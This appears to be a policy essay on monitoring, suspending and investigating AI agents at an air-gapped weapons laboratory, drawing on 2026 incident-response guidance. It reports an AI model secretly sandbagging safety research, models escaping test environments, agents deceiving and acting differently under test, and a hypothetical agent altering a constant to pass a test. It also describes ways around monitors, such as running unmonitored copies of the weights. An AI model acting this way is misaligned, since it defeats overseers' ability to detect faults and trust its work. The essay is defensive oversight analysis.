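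*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of outside testing with deep access revealed several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July 2026. OpenAI builds models and employs specialists in monitoring them, so a laboratory that never tests its own monitor should expect it to have gaps too.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitors, such as that the monitors cover every internal use of agents and would detect an agent that had gone rogue. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which has announced a pilot of this approach with OpenAI, so he has an interest in the demand for it. But the claims are well chosen, and an enclave's security staff could test them too. Coverage is a good place to start, because a monitor's detection rate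 is irrelevant to an agent that nobody has connected to it. Outside evaluators would need clearances, and perhaps access to several compartments, which adds more people to the group that Sagan would want to keep small.

AI monitors are still useful. They read everything without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers, and they can raise an alarm within seconds. The AI Security Institute's primer says that researchers poorly understand the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques, but this does not mean the techniques have been shown to fail. An enclave should use AI monitors for the first reading and measure how much they miss.

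### Poor work that breaks no rule

The calculations so far assume that a harmful act looks at least slightly different from an ordinary one. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done poorer work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly failed to detect it. An agent that holds back this way need not open a forbidden file or run a suspicious command, so to detect it an overseer has to know how good the work could have been.

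An agent's work is easy to check on some tasks. If it has to make a routine faster, a script can time the new version and compare its output with the old one's. The research that a weapons laboratory most wants help with is much harder to check. The United States halted explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so its laboratories have to answer many questions with simulations and smaller experiments. A study of how plutonium ages can take years. If an agent suggests a mediocre experiment and calls it the best available, the scientists may not find out until they have spent the money, and they may never find out.

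Repeating an agent's calculations can show whether those results are correct, but not whether the agent chose the right designs to simulate. In the MADA trial, which had 1,800 simulation runs, staff could have repeated 180 of them for a tenth of the original computing cost. To check the agents' choice of designs, a laboratory would need a second search by a different model or by people, which could double the cost.

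*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, published in the newsletter secureainow, summarises METR's findings as showing that agents trained to complete tasks will cut corners and deceive when a task is hard and nobody is watching closely. The newsletter campaigns for AI safety and its wording is sweeping, but difficult tasks and light oversight are common in research that is hard to check. A laboratory that checks only the results that are easy to check could give an agent an excellent record even if the rest of its work is poor.

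The laboratory can partly remedy this by mixing in tasks whose answers it already knows. If the 40 agents finish 2,000 tasks a day and 2% of these are tests, staff get 40 test results a day. They would need about 170 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 60%, so a general decline of that size would probably show within a week. A decline confined to one sensitive subject would take much longer to detect, because few test tasks would concern it. Past weapons data, which no public model has seen, would make good test questions if the agents' compartments allow it.

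It is safer to give agents the most freedom where wrong or lazy answers are easy to detect. Before seeing an agent's proposal for a long and costly study, physicists can write down what they expect and which options they want compared. If the proposal leaves out a promising option on their list, they can require the agent to explain why.

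## Suspending an agent and assessing the damage

If the agent's explanation is poor, or a monitor has caught something worse than a missing option, the laboratory has to decide whether to stop the agent. It then has to find out what else the agent has done. NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on this in October 2026, after models had escaped from several companies' test environments. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices. A weapons laboratory could adopt most of them with small changes, but the practices on reporting conflict with its secrecy rules.

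### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits its operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

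"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If an outsider hides a command in a document that the agent reads, or plants a backdoor in the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. This helps separate misalignment from hacking in the statistics, but staff rarely know during an incident which one they face, so a laboratory should respond to both in the same way until it has found the cause.

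The definition is a poor fit for some of the worst things that could happen in research. Suppose one of the 40 agents on the hypothetical cluster puts a wrong constant into a routine that it has permission to edit. It has not opened a forbidden file or avoided a monitor, so it may not have breached any limit. The NSA (2026) announcement of the guidance gives three examples of control incidents: unsanctioned network activity, moving sensitive data and breaking into systems. None of them covers the wrong constant. An enclave should therefore broaden the definition and treat any unexplained change that an agent makes to scientific results as at least a near-miss.

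### Ten voluntary practices

The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. It focuses especially on models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). An AI company's research cluster clearly fits this description, but a weapons laboratory that runs a finished model fits only marginally. However, the NSA's announcement calls the guidance "particularly crucial" for people who protect national security systems, which include classified networks. A press release cannot make the practices binding, so for now each laboratory or its parent agency decides whether to adopt them.

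The practices follow five stages. The last column of the table gives the changes that an air-gapped site with compartments would probably need.

| Stage | Practice | At an air-gapped, compartmented site |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Mostly as written |
| | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Drills as written; outside auditors need clearances |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | As written within a compartment; needs a way to link alerts between compartments |
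| | 4. Validating and securing monitors | As written, on a copy of the system without secret data |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Only people with access to everything the agent read can open the full record |
| | 6. Mitigating and shutting down | As written |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | As written, but a corrected model has to come in through the gap |
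| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Needs a version without secrets |
| | 9. Notifying government | Needs a named office with the right clearances |
| | 10. Sharing information publicly | Possible only in general terms, and often late |

The agencies recommend limiting network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and an air gap is already stricter than that. Their advice to give agents only the access a task requires is the same as the need-to-know principle. They also recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that operators discard after a task so that nothing an agent leaves behind survives. A laboratory can't discard a supercomputer, but it can start each task in a new sandbox with temporary storage.

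The agencies also warn about ways agents could copy a model's weights or run the model without monitoring. On a supercomputer, anyone who can read the weights file and submit a job could start an unmonitored copy, so that file needs much tighter permissions than most software.

Practice 2 includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Physicists at another site may be the first to notice that a software library from the enclave gives odd results, but they may not know which project wrote it. Every exported file could carry the address of an unclassified office that forwards reports.

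The agencies also advise organisations to set severity criteria in advance, but leave severity scores to future work. Each laboratory will therefore have to write its own criteria, and should do so before the first incident, when nobody's deadline depends on a low score.

### Stopping the agent or watching it

Investigators often let a human insider keep working for a while. The FBI investigated Aldrich Ames for about nine months before arresting him in February 1994. In January 2001 it gave Robert Hanssen a new post at headquarters so that it could watch him, and it arrested him the next month after he left a package for the Russians in a Virginia park. The bureau accepted some risk of further leaks because it needed evidence for a trial and wanted to learn whom the two men were working with.

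Overseers can pause an AI agent without catching it in the act, because they don't need to prove a case against it at trial. They can save its instructions, its notes, everything it has read and written, and the exact version of its weights, then use these to recompute the model's internal activity at almost any step. Graves points out that an institution can't pause, copy and interrogate a human officer in the same way. Staff should save this material before they switch anything off, because a shutdown can erase data held only in a machine's memory.

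The argument for watching an agent instead of stopping it is that a stopped agent no longer reveals what it was trying to do. An odd edit might be an isolated mistake or the first of several steps, and managers may refuse an expensive halt on the evidence of one edit. Staff can still learn some of this from a stopped agent by starting copies from its saved state on a separate machine and letting them continue the task. However, some models act differently when they suspect a test, and the copies may do so if the machine looks unlike the real cluster, so a harmless continuation is weak evidence of innocence.

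A laboratory could also leave the agent running but hold every action until a person approves it. An agent on the hypothetical cluster takes about 208 actions an hour. Reviewing those at 30 seconds each would take one person about 1.7 hours, so two people could keep up with one agent, and six could do so around the clock. A laboratory could staff this for a few days for one suspected agent, but not for 40.

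Suspending a misaligned agent immediately is nearly always better than waiting. Staff lose a few hours of one agent's work but keep most of the evidence. Waiting is easier to justify when staff suspect that an attacker is steering the agent, because a sudden stop could warn the attacker. Even then, they should let the agent act only on a copy of the data.

Conventional incident response offers similar choices. A guide from the insurer Beazley (2018) advises that a compromised device may need to be shut down, moved to a separate part of the network or left running for investigators. It also recommends discussing the incident by phone or another separate channel, because intruders who learn they have been detected may destroy evidence. This precaution also makes sense for a cluster whose agents can read tickets and shared files, so the response team should meet in person or use a system no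 agent can access.

### One set of weights, 40 agents

When the FBI arrested Hanssen, it removed the whole threat he posed, but suspending agent 17 removes only one of 40 instances with the same weights. If the weights caused the behaviour, the other 39 could do the same in a similar situation, and so could a replacement for agent 17.

Halting every instance at each alarm would still stop too much of the laboratory's work. The stricter monitor setting described earlier raises 200 false alarms a day, or five per agent. If each alarm suspends one agent for the five minutes that a review takes, the agents lose less than 2% of their time. If each alarm suspends all 40, every 24 hours of work causes almost 17 hours of stoppages, and the cluster is idle about 40% of the time. A sensible policy would suspend the single instance automatically and halt all 40 only when a reviewer confirms that something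 serious has happened.

After that confirmation, the decision depends on how likely it is that the other agents share the fault. Let *p* be that probability, *C* the cost of halting all the agents for a day, and *L* the expected cost of a day's work by agents that do share it. Halting is worthwhile when

p · L > C.

If a halt costs $200,000 a day and a day of faulty work would cost $10 million to find and repair, the laboratory should halt once *p* exceeds 2%. After a confirmed harmful act with no known local cause, *p* is surely higher than that, so the default should be to halt every copy and restart when there is evidence that the fault is local.

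Staff can often get the first such evidence within hours by putting new instances in the situation that agent 17 faced. If each rerun takes 15 minutes and 20 instances work at once, 100 reruns take 75 minutes. If, say, 30 of the 100 make the same harmful edit without agent 17's notes, the fault is probably in the weights, or in instructions and tools that all the agents share. If the edit appears only when the instances have the notes, staff should look for a bad entry in the notes and check whether other agents have copied it. If the edit never appears, staff have learned less, because the fault could be rare or the model could have recognised the rerun as an investigation.

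A long halt disrupts more work at a laboratory that relies heavily on its agents. The agents on this cluster make 2,000 edits to shared routines every day, and replacing them would take 200 programmers if each made ten edits a day. A three-day halt delays 6,000 edits, and agents with 20% spare capacity would need another 15 days to catch up. A laboratory that has moved its programmers to other work may be unable to maintain its code during the halt, and its managers will want a quick restart whatever the investigators have found.

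Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to decide beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing. For the agents, this means keeping an older model or a few programmers ready for urgent repairs and finding out which jobs an operator cannot safely interrupt. An agent that stops halfway through a patch may leave a machine unusable, and one that controls laboratory equipment may have to put the equipment into a safe state before stopping.

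An agent's work can also continue after the agent has stopped. Its simulations may be waiting in the scheduler's queue, its sub-agents may be finishing their parts, and other agents may act on messages it left. A complete suspension therefore covers its queued jobs, sub-agents and credentials as well.

### Who may stop and restart the agents

Johnson reports that the guidance recommends "shut down policies" for taking a model or a test offline. It also calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have been informed of the risks. Involving executives makes sense for a restart but is too slow for an urgent stop, since the 40 agents together perform more than 8,000 actions in the hour it might take to find and brief a director.

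Authority at a government laboratory is also divided. The official who authorised the system can withdraw its authorisation, the project leader assigns the agents' tasks, and the security office can usually suspend an account. The developer of a model on an isolated network can at most give advice. In early 2026, NNSA ordered a pause in work with Anthropic's models within days. An agency can therefore stop a model at several sites at once, but not fast enough for an urgent stop.

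Many people should have the power to stop an agent. Energy Department safety rules already require the department's laboratories to let workers stop a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure somebody. A similar rule could let any reviewer, operator or scientist suspend an agent, and let the person in charge of a shift suspend all of them. Nobody should be punished for a mistaken stop, because people who expect a reprimand will wait until they are certain.

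Compartments make even this harder, because a shift leader without access to compartment B cannot judge what a halt would interrupt there. Each compartment could give the shift leader a list showing only whether each of its agents can stop immediately or needs a few minutes to finish safely. The shift leader could then halt the agents without learning what they do.

Far fewer people should be able to restart the agents than to suspend them. The project leader wants the results, so should not make the decision alone. A reasonable rule would require two signatures, one from an executive who has read the findings and one from an overseer whose own work does not depend on the agents. If investigators have found a local cause, such as a faulty tool, the agents can resume once staff have repaired it and rerun the original situation.

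A fault in the weights is much harder to resolve because the laboratory cannot repair it. The laboratory can return to an earlier model, wait months for a new one to arrive and be approved, or restart the faulty model with fewer permissions. The agents on this cluster could perhaps keep reading code and comparing results while people make all the edits. Managers will be tempted to restore the old permissions one at a time, so each restoration should require the same two signatures.

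### Tracing what the agent touched

Suppose reviewers confirm that agent 17 altered a constant in compartment A to make a failing test pass. The model had been running on the cluster for 60 days, and agent 17 had made about 3,000 edits to shared routines in that time. At ten minutes per edit, one person could check them in 500 hours, or about 63 working days. If the fault is in the weights, which all 40 agents share, then all 120,000 of their edits are suspect, and ten people would need a working year to check them.

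The laboratory could instead restore the code to its state before the model began editing it. This is quick if the old versions still exist, but it throws away two months of mostly good work. Removing only the suspect edits is difficult because later edits often build on them.

A compromise is to restore or fully review the few routines that matter most and sample the rest. If people examine a random 3,000 of the other edits and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are harmful. Nearly 120 harmful edits could still remain, so sampling cannot show that a routine is safe enough for a weapon's certification to depend on it.

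After checking the code, the laboratory has to trace where the code and its results went. Simulations may have used numbers from the altered routine, reports may include figures from those simulations, and staff may have exported some of the code to other sites. The laboratory can trace these links only if it recorded which versions of the routines and data each simulation used. Suppose it finds from these records that 400 simulations used the altered constant. If each takes six hours and the machine can run ten at a time, repeating them all would take ten days.

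Many of those reruns would be unnecessary. Physicists can correct the constant and repeat a few of the simulations most sensitive to it. If a result changes by 0.05% when its stated uncertainty is 2%, they can keep it and everything that depends on it. They should first repeat the work that is most likely to be wrong and would do the most harm if it were, and put off reruns that need a lot of compute and support no current decision.

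The search may lead to compartment B, where A's investigators have no right to look. The investigators could circulate the identifier of each faulty output and ask every compartment to search its own records for it. B's staff would then repeat their own simulations without telling A what the simulations were for. This works only if identifiers stay attached to the data from the beginning, which is easy to arrange in advance, but the identifiers are very hard to reconstruct later.

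A checklist from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, includes the question of whether an organisation could prove that its files were not tampered with or could only report finding no evidence of tampering. An agent with wide permissions could have altered a file without leaving an obvious trace. If the enclave hashed every important file each day and sent the hashes to a machine that no agent could reach, it could prove that a file had not changed. Without those hashes, it may have to treat every file the agent could have written to as suspect.

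The laboratory also has to review the logs, which at 4 gigabytes a day come to 240 gigabytes over 60 days, far too much for people to read. The suspended model should not investigate itself, so the laboratory needs another model with the right access. The SANS checklist includes the related question of whether an organisation could switch to capacity it controls if its model provider refused to handle its files during an incident. An isolated laboratory with only one model would have no alternative available.

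Some of the damage is in people's judgments rather than in files. Graves observes that a company can patch a model but "cannot recall an intelligence estimate". She asks whether officials would know which judgments to reopen if they learned after six months that an agent had distorted their analysis. At a weapons laboratory, such judgments could include a decision to certify a component, or to fund one experiment and cancel another. For each important decision, the laboratory should record which agents contributed and what they contributed.

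Even that record will miss options the agent never presented, such as a family of designs it overlooked, because there are no simulations of them to repeat. Staff may also have absorbed the agent's view of the problem. Graves recalls that before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them because it assumed Egypt would not attack without air superiority. Scientists who have spent two months believing that a design is a dead end may likewise dismiss new evidence for it. Reviewers who never worked with the agent are better placed to reconsider such conclusions.

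### Reporting across a classification boundary

Agent 17's developer needs the transcript to find out what went wrong and train a better model. Other sites that run the same weights need a warning, preferably the same day. But the transcript contains whatever the agent read in compartment A, and even which model a project uses may be secret. The laboratory could therefore leave the fault in place at a dozen other sites by following the classification rules.

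A warning to other sites can be very short, while the developer needs detail and can usually wait a few days for it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck from a May 2026 workshop, makes a similar distinction. It describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority.

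The developer's cleared staff can examine the full transcript inside the enclave. They know the model best, and no classified information has to leave. But they are few, they may lack access to compartment A, and the colleagues who train the next model usually work outside the enclave. They also work for the company whose product failed, so somebody else should check their conclusions. Their most useful contribution may be to design an unclassified task that causes the same failure, which their colleagues can then study freely.

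Intelligence agencies often sanitise a report, removing the secrets so that readers with lower clearances can see it. Sanitising a report about an AI agent's failure can also remove the cause of the failure. If agent 17 makes the harmful edit in 30 of 100 reruns of the original situation, but in only 2 of 100 reruns of a version about an ordinary metal, the developer will learn little from the second version. Staff should therefore run the sanitised version themselves before they release it.

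A fixed form, of the kind that could carry fault reports out through an air gap, works better than prose for urgent warnings. If the form offered 20 types of failure and five levels of severity for each approved model, there would be 100 possible messages about each model, and a classification officer could approve them all in advance. Staff could then send one within minutes of confirming an incident. If the timing of a message would reveal too much, every site could send a form every day, usually marked "no incident".

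These forms need a recipient, which is the argument for a government intermediary. One office could hold clearances for every site, compare reports about the same model weights, and warn both the developer and the other users. In US aviation, NASA receives reports of pilots' mistakes, removes identifying details and passes on the lessons, so pilots need not report directly to the regulator that could punish them. An office for AI incidents could similarly spare a laboratory from telling its rivals or its funding agency exactly what its agents did.

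The office would hold a list of the faults in models across the government's most secret sites, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Choosing an agency is also difficult. The NSA has the clearances and helped write the guidance, but it also collects foreign intelligence and may want to keep a fault secret if foreign governments use the same model. NIST has less reason to hide a fault but less access to classified work. NNSA could do the job for its own laboratories, but it also wants their agents to finish their work.

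The division of labour is unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Laboratories that already run agents can't wait for that work to finish, but they could agree on a common form now, send it to NNSA for the time being, and define the role of cleared developer staff in their contracts.

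They should also practise for several incidents at once. The SANS checklist includes whether an organisation has rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week. That scenario is realistic for laboratories that share a model, though it might seem pessimistic for ordinary cyberattacks. A fault in the weights can appear at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia within days, and all three would call the same few cleared advisers.
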